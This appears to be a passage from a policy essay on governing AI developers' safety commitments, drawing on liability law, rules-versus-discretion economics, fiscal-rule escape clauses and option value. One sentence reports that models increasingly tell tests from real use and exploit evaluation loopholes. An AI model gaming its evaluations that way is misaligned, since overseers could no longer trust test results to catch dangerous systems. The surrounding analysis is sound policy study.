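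People are also affected to very different degrees. A hospital whose systems fail loses far more than someone whose bank website is down for an hour. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* examines whether votes should be weighted by how much each person is affected. But weighting them would require estimating each group's risk, and the board and its critics already disagree about the risks. Some losses should arguably not count at all. Brennan gives the example of a hamburger seller who loses profits when a competitor opens next door. A rival AI company likewise loses customers when a good model comes out, but this hardly entitles it to vote on the release.

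Anna Stilz, one of the critics Fung and Gray discuss, objects that even a minority with a vote can lack the numbers to defend its vital interests. If an AI model endangered mainly the customers of a few small water utilities, a worldwide vote could easily go against them. Stilz also thinks a company can legitimately govern itself without being democratic. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, finds that no single principle of inclusion settles every case.

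These objections are strong against giving all affected people a vote, but much weaker against giving them some influence. Fung and Gray note that influence can be a right to speak, or a duty on the decision-maker to review how a decision affects others. They also describe a modest use of the principle as an alarm. If a decision threatens people's important interests and those people cannot respond, something may be wrong, even if the remedy is not a vote.

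### Making the company pay

One remedy is to let the company act without consent but charge it for the damage. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two ways the law can protect what someone is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take or destroy it without asking, but must pay a price that a court or other public body sets. Accident law mostly uses liability rules, because drivers cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone they might injure. An AI developer could never get consent from everyone it might harm either, and a liability rule can substitute for that consent. In principle, it makes directors consider harm to outsiders even if they care only about profit.

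The main limit on liability is the company's ability to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that loosening a safeguard would earn a company $2 billion and create a 1% chance of an accident costing the public $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the gain. But if the company can pay at most $100 billion, its expected bill is only $1 billion, and it profits by going ahead. Liability would deter it only if it had more than $200 billion to lose.

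The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. Suppose a company with $180 billion could halve the 1% risk by spending $1.5 billion on precautions. Under strict liability, where it pays for any accident it causes, the precautions would cut its expected bill from $1.8 billion to $0.9 billion, saving less than they cost. Under negligence, if those precautions count as adequate care, they eliminate the whole $1.8 billion, so the company takes them. A negligence rule requires courts to know what adequate care is, however, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on how careful AI companies must be, or on whether the developer or the user should pay for what a model does.

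*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether AI developers could pay a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout thought that many AI start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but the figures date from mid-2025 and both companies have grown enormously since. A much larger liability would now be a better test of their ability to pay. Their market value is a poor guide to what victims of a disaster could collect, because it rests largely on future profits that the same disaster might wipe out.

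Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance. Shavell finds that this works well if insurers can observe how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured company may take less care than an uninsured one, because its own assets are no longer at stake. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers more easily than whether a developer's tests would catch a dangerous model. In the $1 trillion example, a $20 billion policy would cover only 2% of the damage. Allen (2026) also warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers may not want the business.

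Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, still favours a narrow mandate to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual insurer owned by the developers. But Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem, and asks whether the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Overconfidence and competition for market share probably matter at least as much. If so, liability will deter less than the arithmetic implies, even when a company can pay in full.

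### Public regulation

Calabresi and Melamed also explain when it is better to forbid something than to put a price on it. If a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, the state could tax the sale by the amount of damage to the neighbours. But if the tax would be too high for anyone to pay, the state can ban the sale and save the cost of calculating the tax. Prohibition also makes sense when nobody can value the harm in an acceptable way. Both reasons apply to the worst AI risks. A court cannot compensate people who have died, and after a large enough disaster there may be no functioning court or solvent company.

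A regulator can therefore protect outsiders before an accident, without depending on directors' consciences or the company's assets. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a bill of this kind. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), it might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models. But the draft would override state AI laws, so outsiders could lose protection if the federal power went unused.

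Shavell cautions that safety regulation in general works only as well as regulators can design the rules. In AI, the companies have most of the evidence about the risks. A national regulator also answers to voters in one country, while a model released there can do damage anywhere.

Governments can loosen their commitments too. In early October 2026, the White House's AI task force warned developers that they had to report and fix security incidents or face consequences. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November the task force's officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months. They argued that the threat of punishment discouraged companies from reporting incidents. The concern is reasonable, because regulators and victims can do little about incidents they never hear of. But if a company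 had relied on public enforcement to justify weak internal rules, outsiders would have been less protected within weeks.

### What outsiders lose when a company holds back

People who have no vote do not always benefit from a stricter safeguard. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) argues that decisions about using AI should account for what would happen without it. Its examples include software that helps radiologists detect cancer. If a hospital stops using the software after a widely reported mistake, the patients whose tumours it would have found are harmed too, but nobody can identify them.

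Suppose an extra month of testing before a model's release would cost the public $300 million, because defenders could have used the model to prevent attacks during that month. Suppose also that skipping the test adds a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected cost of the accident is $100 million, so the delay hurts outsiders on balance. If the accident would cost $100 billion, its expected cost is $1 billion and they are better off waiting. A board should therefore also hear from people who would gain from a release. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* argues that people whom a decision would help, as well as those it would harm, can have a claim to take part in it. A company that reserved board seats for outsiders should not fill all of them with people who focus on accidents.

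The effect on rivals is harder to judge. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree with Anthropic that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% if a careful company leads the field and 3% if a less careful rival does. Loosening a safeguard would guarantee that the careful company keeps its lead, but raise the chance of a disaster under its lead to 1.5%. Keeping the safeguard is then worse for the public only if it gives the rival more than a one-in-four chance of taking the lead. A short delay would rarely give the rival that much of a chance, but a year-long pause might.

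Rivals also sometimes copy the careful company, though the argument assumes they ignore what it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. This is weak evidence about pauses, which are a far bigger sacrifice than giving evaluators access, but it suggests that a company should not assume its restraint will have no effect on others.

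Better evidence could narrow these disagreements. Records of how directors voted on proposals to loosen commitments, and whether they discussed harm to the public, would show how likely they are to object on outsiders' behalf. Incident reports from before and after a safeguard changed would help estimate the damage it prevents, although a few years of data may not include any rare disasters. To measure the harm caused by delay, researchers could compare how quickly similar organisations with and without early access to a model fixed serious flaws. After a company pauses, they could track whether customers and staff move to less careful rivals, whether those rivals release stronger models sooner, and whether any adopt the same safeguard.

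## When is it better to bind oneself in advance than to decide case by case?

Making a company pay for harm to outsiders, or giving outsiders seats on its board, would bring its interests closer to the public's. But even a company that weighed every loss correctly could have a reason to bind itself, because using discretion (choosing the best action in each case) can leave it worse off than following a fixed rule that it sometimes regrets.

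### A plan that falls apart without new information

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the houses would be worth $20 million to their owners, floods would do $80 million of damage to them, and levees would cost the government $50 million. If everyone believed the government would never build levees, nobody would build houses there. But once the houses exist, levees prevent $80 million of damage for $50 million, so a sensible government builds them. The owners foresee this and build, and society ends up $30 million worse off than if the land had stayed empty.

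The government learned nothing new, and its aims never changed. Economists call its original plan time-inconsistent, because the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this can happen even in a society of identical households.

Kydland and Prescott show the problem with two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ what people do in response, and S the welfare of society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices depend on policy. In the second period x₁ has already happened, so a government using discretion chooses π₂ to satisfy

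∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

But people chose x₁ partly by predicting π₂. A government planning from the start would add this effect to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

Deciding case by case gives the best result only if expected policy does not affect earlier behaviour or if the change in behaviour does not matter.

Their main application is inflation. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government minimises the square of inflation plus four times unemployment. Its best choice is then 2% inflation, whatever people expect. People therefore expect 2%, so nobody is surprised and unemployment stays where it was. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have the same unemployment but stable prices.

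A safety framework can fail in the same way. Suppose a company announces that it will delay its next model unless certain safeguards are ready. Building them on time would cost $20 million, and a delay would cost $100 million. The expected harm from a release is $60 million without the safeguards and $10 million with them. If the safeguards are not ready when the model is, releasing it anyway is cheaper than delaying, even if the company counts all the harm as its own. Managers who foresee this have little reason to spend $20 million of their budgets on safeguards. If the company could not release the model without them, the managers would spend the money, and the total cost, including expected harm, would be $30 million instead of $60 million. Anthropic hoped its original promise to pause would have this effect.

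The time-inconsistency argument for binding oneself applies only where somebody acts on the promise before it comes due. Kydland and Prescott describe this as the difference between a game against nature and a game against people who form expectations. A promise to pause affects what staff build and what rivals and officials plan. But a promise to use a particular biology test mostly affects what the company learns, so time inconsistency gives the company little reason to fix the choice of test in advance.

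Time inconsistency also makes broken promises harder to interpret. Anthropic said it withdrew its commitment to pause because of what it had learned about governments and the evidence. That may be right, but a company that had learned nothing could also have wanted to withdraw once the pause looked expensive. A better test is whether Anthropic would have agreed in 2023 to drop the commitment in these circumstances.

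### When only the company knows how dangerous a model is

A rule in Kydland and Prescott's sense can respond to evidence, as long as it settles the response in advance, as "Pause if the model passes this test" does. But a rule cannot depend on the many things a developer knows about its models that outsiders cannot check. Whoever writes the rule must therefore choose between using the developer's knowledge and limiting its bias.

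In a simple model of the trade-off, the company's permissiveness with a new AI system ranges from 0 (keeping it inside the company) to 1 (a general release with ordinary safeguards). The right level is equally likely to be anywhere on this scale, and only the company learns it. The company always wants a level 0.3 above the right one. The loss is the square of the difference between the company's actual level and the right one.

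With full discretion, the company is always 0.3 too permissive, so the loss is 0.3², or 0.090. A fixed rule of 0.5 removes this bias but doesn't use any of the company's knowledge, so its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083, which is only slightly lower.

A cap of 0.7 lets the company choose any level up to 0.7. If the right level is below 0.4, the company gets the level it wants and the loss is 0.090. This happens 40% of the time and adds 0.036 to the average loss. In the other 60% of cases the company stops at 0.7, which ranges from 0.3 too high to 0.3 too low. The average squared error in these cases is 0.03, which adds 0.018. The average loss is therefore 0.054, well below that of either alternative.

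| Rule | Average loss, right level between 0 and 1 | Average loss, right level between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Fixed rule at the midpoint | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Cap with freedom below it | 0.054 (cap at 0.7) | 0.072 (cap at 1.7) |

Doubling the range of possible right levels quadruples the loss from the fixed rule, because the rule's typical error doubles and the loss is the square of the error. The loss from discretion stays the same, since the company still follows the facts and overshoots by 0.3. The cap remains the best of the three, but its advantage over discretion falls from 40% to 20% because it now constrains the company in 30% of cases instead of 60%. Greater uncertainty is therefore a strong argument against prescribing an exact level, but a much weaker one against having a limit.

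A larger bias has the opposite effect. If b is the bias and R is the width of the range, the best cap is R − b above the bottom of the range, and its loss is b²(1 − 4b/(3R)). Once b reaches half of R, the cap constrains the company in every case and becomes a fixed rule. With a range from 0 to 1, a competitive race that raised the company's bias from 0.3 to 0.5 would be enough to turn the best cap into a fixed rule.

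The cap has a serious safety weakness. If a model is so dangerous that the right level is 0.1, the company chooses 0.4, and a cap of 0.7 doesn't prevent this. Capability thresholds can help because they make the limit depend on a test. Suppose a test that outsiders can check shows whether the right level is above or below 0.5. The best limits are then 0.25 for the more dangerous models and 0.75 for the others, and the average loss falls to 0.021. Even if the test misclassified one model in ten, the loss would be about 0.037.

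### When a simple cap is the best rule

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) shows when no more complicated rule can do better than a cap. It models a person who is planning how much to save and expects to be tempted to spend. Before the temptation arrives, the person values spending c now and keeping k for later at θU(c) + W(k). At the moment of choice, this becomes θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation. The number θ measures how much the person really needs the money now, and nobody else can observe it. When planning, the person can forbid some later choices but cannot use fines or rewards.

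They prove that the best rule always includes a binding limit on spending, provided that θ has an upper bound. People with the greatest needs want to spend more than any possible need could justify, so giving them a choice does no good. The company in the example is in the same position whenever the right level is above 0.7, because it then wants more than 1. The best cap also constrains some less extreme cases. In both models, it equals what would be right on average across all the cases it constrains. In the example, those are the cases where the right level is between 0.4 and 1.

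Whether a limit with complete freedom on the safe side is the whole answer depends on how common the different cases are. If f is the probability density of θ, the condition is

θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for every θ below the point where the limit starts to bind. With β = 0.7, a 1% rise in θ may lower the density by at most about 4.3%. With β = 0.5 the figure is 3%, so the condition becomes stricter as temptation grows. A uniform distribution always satisfies it.

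The condition fails when cases fall into separate clusters. Suppose the right level of permissiveness is 0.2 for nine models in ten and 0.7 for the tenth, and the company always wants 0.3 more than the right level. The best cap is 0.25, with an average loss of 0.0225. But a rule could allow only levels up to 0.2 or exactly 0.81. With a dangerous model the company wants 0.5, which is slightly closer to 0.2, so it chooses 0.2. With a safer model it wants 1 and chooses 0.81. The average loss falls to about 0.001. If models divide this sharply, a framework might do better to allow a small trial or a wide release but forbid the steps in between, which a company could use to go slightly too far.

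### Setting the limit again for each model

A developer makes these decisions repeatedly, and what was true of its last model will often be true of the next. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, study a government whose spending needs similarly persist from year to year. The rule this government would choose once for all time differs from the one it would choose afresh each year. The two rules would be the same if each year's needs were independent of the last.

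A government choosing its rule afresh would set a debt limit based on its current debt and the previous year's needs. The best rule chosen once for all time also makes tomorrow's limits too loose if spending is high today. This discourages the government from exaggerating its needs, because if its needs are really low today, they will probably be low tomorrow as well, when loose limits would do it the most harm.

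AI developers should not copy this method. In the debt model, it can drive a government to the maximum possible debt, and the prospect of weak safeguards would hardly deter a company if other people suffered the consequences. The yearly debt limit is a better guide. A developer could set the limits for each AI model before testing it, using results from the previous model, and apply any amendment only to the next one. The earlier results would narrow the range of limits likely to be right, much as a test does. But the company would know that a reassuring report on one model leads to a looser limit for the next, so outsiders would need to check the earlier results too.

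### Paying or proving one's way out

A cap does the most harm when the right level is far above anything its drafters considered. An escape clause can deal with this by letting the company break the cap if it accepts a penalty. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can dismiss the banker, but it suffers a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times dismissal is not worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the penalty, so the banker gives way before being dismissed.

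Suppose the cap on permissiveness is 0.7 and the right level turns out to be 1.5. Keeping the cap causes a loss of 0.64, while letting the company choose causes a loss of only 0.09. The public is better off if the company breaks the cap whenever the right level is above 1. A penalty equivalent to a loss of 0.36 for the company would make it break the cap in exactly those cases, because when the right level is 1, the company wants 1.3, which is 0.6 above the cap.

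However, a company that wants to break the cap enough will accept the penalty, whether or not it should break the cap. If competition doubled the company's bias to 0.6, the same penalty would let it break the cap whenever the right level was above 0.7, and it would overshoot by 0.6 each time. The size of the penalty is also hard to control. In later work, Lohmann rejects the assumptions that the penalty for overriding an institution is zero or infinite. The penalty depends on whether the people who could punish the override notice and care. AI developers often weaken commitments without fully announcing it, so the penalty for a quiet override may be small.

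The alternative is to make the company prove its case. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a rule under which the company can either choose any level up to a cap or request an audit, which reveals the right level, and must then adopt it. Suppose each audit adds 0.04 to the loss. With a cap of 0.7, the company requests an audit whenever the right level is above 0.7, because the audit leaves it 0.3 short of the level it wants and the cap would leave it further short. Allowing audits raises the average loss slightly, from 0.054 to 0.057, because the audits add more to the loss than they remove by correcting errors.

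The escape clause is worth adding only if the cap is also lowered. With a cap of 0.2, the company requests an audit in 80% of cases and the average loss is 0.035. Adding a penalty for requesting an audit when the right level is below 0.4 would reduce the number of audits and cut the average loss to 0.029. A reliable escape clause makes a much stricter default workable, so a developer that adds one without tightening its existing limits may gain nothing.

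Halac and Yared prove that a threshold with this kind of escape clause is the best rule if audits are cheap enough, and that auditing every case is never best. When audits cost more, auditing only the middle cases can be better, provided the rule-maker can stick to outcomes it will later see are inefficient. If it can't, the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever audits are worth having.

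Their main analysis assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. An outside evaluation of an AI model is far less reliable, and the delay it causes may be its biggest drawback. Germany's fiscal rule shows how to make the grounds for an exception easier to verify. Until 2010 the government could exceed its borrowing limit for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must approve its use, along with a plan for repaying the extra debt.

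### How governments used their escape clauses

Fiscal rules, lasting numerical limits on a government's deficit, debt or spending, show how caps and escape clauses work in practice. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 122 economies that had at least one such rule at the end of 2024. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) estimates average compliance at about 60%. Even before the pandemic, between 2009 and 2019, around 20% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits.

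In the model of the company, a cap always holds. If the cap of 0.7 failed in a random 40% of cases, and the company then used its own discretion, the average loss would rise from 0.054 to 0.068. But a cap is more likely to fail when the company most wants to exceed it. If it failed in the 40% of cases where the right level is highest, the average loss would be 0.081, not much lower than under discretion alone.

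More than two-thirds of fiscal rules now have an escape clause that allows the rule to be suspended, over twice the share in 2000. On average, fewer than two clauses a year were active in the 2010s, but 52 were active in 2020. As intended, they let governments spend quickly in an emergency. Ending the suspensions was harder. Alonso and colleagues count 48 active clauses in 2021, 38 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Many clauses set no time limit, and Acalin and colleagues found that suspensions often lasted three or four years, even after the shock had passed.

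The reason for a suspension could also change while it lasted. The European Union suspended its rules because of the pandemic and extended the suspension because of the war in Ukraine. Iceland invoked its clause after an airline went bankrupt, then extended it through 2025 because of the pandemic. The West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended its rules in April 2020 and had not formally reinstated them when Alonso and colleagues wrote.

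Europe has since made wide use of a narrower clause. The think tank Bruegel (2025) explains that a 2024 reform set out a general clause for deep recessions across the EU or the euro area, and a national one for a single country's circumstances. By February 2026, the Council of the EU had activated the national clause for 18 member states so that they could spend more on defence. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) reports that in October the Commission backed a request from Italy, the nineteenth state to ask. By then the EU had widened the clause to cover some spending on energy security.

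Nineteen of the EU's 27 members have requested the exception for military spending, which makes it close to a new rule. But it is more disciplined than the suspensions of 2020. Each state needs the Council's approval, the extra spending may not exceed 1.5% of GDP a year, and the Commission must find that it does not endanger the country's finances over the medium term. Belgium's forecast spending growth of 3.1% for 2027 is above its 2.5% ceiling but within its allowance for military spending. The penalties are weaker than these conditions. The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) notes that the EU has never fined a member state or suspended its funds under the procedure that enforces the rules. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026) reports that in the same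 week the Commission judged only eight of 17 euro-area draft budgets for 2027 compliant.

Acalin and colleagues conclude that flexibility has not been enough to improve compliance. They recommend correction mechanisms, which specify in advance how and when a government must return to its limits. About 40% of countries with fiscal rules have one. In a comparison with similar countries, those that adopted a mechanism with preset triggers paid about 0.3 percentage points less to borrow, relative to a safe benchmark, after six months and 0.75 points less after a year. Lenders apparently found a government's promise to return to its limits more believable when it had specified how it would do so. An AI developer could similarly make every use of an escape clause expire on a fixed date unless the board renews it, and state beforehand which safeguards it will restore first.

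Advanced economies with stronger fiscal rules exceed their deficit limits by less, but this doesn't prove that the rules cause restraint, because governments that want to control spending probably also write stronger rules. In emerging and developing economies, the relationship is too weak to distinguish from chance.

### How AI models differ from budgets

A deficit is a single number that statisticians can publish within months, so everyone eventually learns whether a government exceeded its limit. How permissive an AI release is depends on many things, including who gets access, which requests the model refuses and how closely the company monitors its use. A company can respect a limit on one of these and loosen another. Outsiders may never learn what the right level of permissiveness was, especially if a risky release happens to cause no accident.

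Squared losses also treat too much caution and too much permissiveness as equally bad. If being too permissive does ten times as much harm as being too cautious by the same amount, the best cap in the example falls from 0.7 to 0.24. The company always wants at least 0.3, so it would always choose 0.24, and the cap would work as a fixed rule. The case for letting a company choose freely below a limit is therefore weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, where a mistake could be catastrophic and hard to reverse.

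The largest difference is who sets the limit. A legislature can restrain a government, and the person in Amador and colleagues' model sets the savings rule before feeling any temptation. An AI company writes its own framework, and part of its bias is present from the start because it never bears most of the harm to outsiders. Suppose 0.2 of the 0.3 bias is permanent and only 0.1 appears under the pressure of a release. A company planning ahead would correct only the 0.1, so it would set its cap at 1.1 instead of 0.7, and the average loss to the public would be 0.081 instead of 0.054. Binding itself in advance protects a company against its own later temptation, but a limit that also protects outsiders has to be set by someone who takes their losses into account.

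## How much is flexibility worth while evidence is still arriving?

A company or regulator that sets a limit today has to rely on today's evidence about what AI models can do. If better evidence is coming, it can be better to put off a decision that would be hard to reverse. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

The idea that being able to choose later, with more knowledge, has value entered environmental economics in 1974 through *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice about wild land. An owner who preserves the land now can still build on it later, after learning how valuable it is in its natural state, but an owner who builds now can't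 reverse the decision. Cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher by his own account, long compared the two choices by their average outcomes and so left out this value.

Let A be the later payoff from leaving things as they are and B the later payoff from the irreversible step, both uncertain today. The option value of waiting is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

The expression on the left is the average payoff for someone who learns the facts and then picks the better course. The expression on the right is the best average payoff for someone who must choose before learning them. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. It also doesn't depend on the person disliking risk. But the difference is zero if they learn nothing by waiting, which is why the OECD defines this kind of option value as the value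 of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

### Waiting for a test

Suppose a company can loosen a safeguard on a new model. Loosening it brings a gain of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of L if it is unsafe. The chance that it is unsafe is 8%. With L = 100, loosening now has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2, so a company that considered only the expected value would go ahead.

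A conclusive test would take a few months, and by then the gain would have fallen to 8. The company would loosen the safeguard only if the model passed, so waiting is worth 0.92 × 8 = 7.36. Compared with immediate release, waiting loses 1.84 of expected gain but avoids 8 of expected harm. A permanent ban on loosening is worth zero, because it also makes the test useless. Both the ban and immediate release give up the chance to respond to the result, and in this example the ban loses slightly more value.

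Waiting is better when L is above 23. If the company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it fast enough to limit the harm to 20, loosening now is worth 7.6, so there is no reason to wait. If it publishes the model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, and L could be very large. Option value therefore supports caution mainly about steps the company can't reverse.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test will probably be inconclusive. If the test had a one-in-five chance of giving a clear answer, and the company kept the safeguard whenever the answer was unclear, waiting would still be worth 1.47 when L = 100. This matters because the evidence on biological risks has often stayed ambiguous.

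The argument for keeping options open is strongest when the choice is all or nothing. If a company can choose how many customers receive a model, and harm does not rise in proportion to that number, expecting to learn more does not always favour a smaller first release.

### When the decider may ignore the result

So far we have assumed that the company always obeys the test. If it instead ignores a bad result with probability m, perhaps because a rival is about to release something similar, the option to wait is worth 7.36 − 0.08mL. The table compares this with a permanent ban, which is always worth zero.

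| Chance of ignoring a bad result | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.36 | 7.36 | 7.36 |
| 5% | 6.96 | 3.36 | −32.64 |
| 10% | 6.56 | −0.64 | −72.64 |
| 50% | 3.36 | −32.64 | −392.64 |
| Flexibility beats a ban if the chance is below | 92% | 9.2% | 0.92% |

When the possible harm, L, is 100, even a very unreliable company should stay flexible. When L is 1,000, a company that ignores one bad result in ten would do better with a permanent ban, even though the ban blocks the 92% of models that are safe. Flexibility is therefore worth less when the possible harm is larger or the company is less trustworthy, and each factor strengthens the effect of the other.

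Failing to detect a dangerous model does the same damage as ignoring a test result that identifies one. If the test misses 5% of unsafe models and the company ignores 5% of the bad results, the company fails to stop 9.75% of unsafe models. At L = 1,000, that makes the ban better. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so the miss rate may be rising as the stakes rise.

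A fixed rule can also respond to evidence, which weakens this case for permanent bans. A company that must loosen the safeguard if the model passes a named test, and keep it otherwise, gets the full 7.36 and loses nothing by being unable to disregard the result. If nobody can name the right test in advance, the company could let someone with less to gain from a release interpret the evidence. At L = 1,000, cutting the chance of ignoring a bad result from 20% to 5% raises the value of waiting from −8.64 to 3.36.

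### Rules can be hard to undo as well

Irreversibility is also an argument against restricting something too early. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a rule that would end emissions of a pollutant at a cost of $2 billion. The rule would prevent $2.5 billion of damage on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it at once. But in ten years society will learn whether each ton in the environment does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and the rule is worth its cost only at the higher figure. Waiting is slightly better, because it saves an expected $1.33 billion in costs and adds an expected $1.24 billion in damage.

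The result depends on how long the pollution lasts. If it clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion and society should adopt the rule immediately. Greater uncertainty about the damage favors waiting. If the two possible figures are $0 and $40, with the same average, waiting is better by about $0.5 billion, because society would regret the rule more if the pollutant turned out to be harmless. Great uncertainty about the risks of AI is therefore not by itself a reason for strict rules. The reason has to be that the harm would be permanent, or that a wider range of outcomes includes much worse ones and so raises the average.

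Pindyck also considers a rule that society can repeal, recovering part of the cost. With his original numbers, adopting the rule at once becomes the better choice if society could later recover about three-quarters of what it spent. A safeguard that is cheap to remove is easier to justify before the evidence arrives. A company unsure whether a model needs extra monitoring has less reason to hesitate if it can switch the monitoring off after a reassuring test. But the company could also switch it off when the test is not reassuring, so this works only if the company is likely to act on the result.

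Under frameworks that developers write themselves, releasing a model is much harder to reverse than making a safety commitment. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause, but nobody could recall a stolen or published model. The months lost to a needless pause can't be recovered, though the developer can change the rule that caused it.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments are bad at predicting new technologies and slow to correct their mistakes. Their main example is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. The bill would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had SB 1047 become law, legislators would have needed to pass another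 bill to change the $100 million threshold. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator set and update such definitions, with legislators overseeing it.

Winter and Bullock propose that governments hold off on restrictive rules for now and spend almost without limit on being able to regulate later. That means requiring companies to report on their models, auditing them, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts and helping laboratories guard their models' weights. They stress security because a government or company can delay a dangerous model only if nobody has already stolen it. A commitment to protect weights therefore preserves options, and a developer has little reason to wait for more evidence before making it binding.

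Removing a power can also be hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023. They thought it probably would not have repealed the ban early or passed federal rules to replace the state laws.

Winter and Bullock make a strong case for gathering information, which takes few resources and is useful whatever happens. Their case for holding off on regulation is less convincing. A government's option to regulate later has value only if the government will use it when the evidence turns bad, and the table above applies to governments as much as to companies. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that building the capacity takes years and that the time for a measured response may pass. They also leave broad emergency powers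 off their list because a government could abuse them, which is prudent but leaves the government with fewer ways to act quickly.

Liability also spares governments from deciding too early. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Joshua Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios because it responds to what people have learned by the time it applies. It works worst where the harm is larger than the company could pay for, which is also where an untrustworthy decision-maker does the most damage.

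### Does faster progress justify faster loosening?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that rapid progress can be a reason to move slowly, though companies often treat it as a reason to move quickly. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become.

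Let Q<sub>O</sub> and Q<sub>N</sub> be the quality of the old and new technologies, g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. Let μ be the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it would arrive, η the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and δ the damage per unit of quality. In the version they use for their calculations, a sector should adopt the new technology when

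Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)].

The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the chance of getting trapped multiplied by what the sector would then permanently lose, which is the output of the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new one produces. As time passes without a disaster, μ, the believed probability that one is coming, falls and more sectors should switch. If μ starts at 20% and the expected wait for a coming disaster is 20 years, μ falls to about 13% after ten quiet years and 8% after twenty.

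Faster growth makes the new technology more attractive today, but it also makes the permanent damage grow faster. Suppose net damage starts out equal to the technology's current annual output and grows at the same rate as the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of that damage is 71 times current annual output if growth is 2.6% a year, and 500 times if growth is 3.8%. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach every sector at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one, although the first sectors should start sooner when growth is higher.

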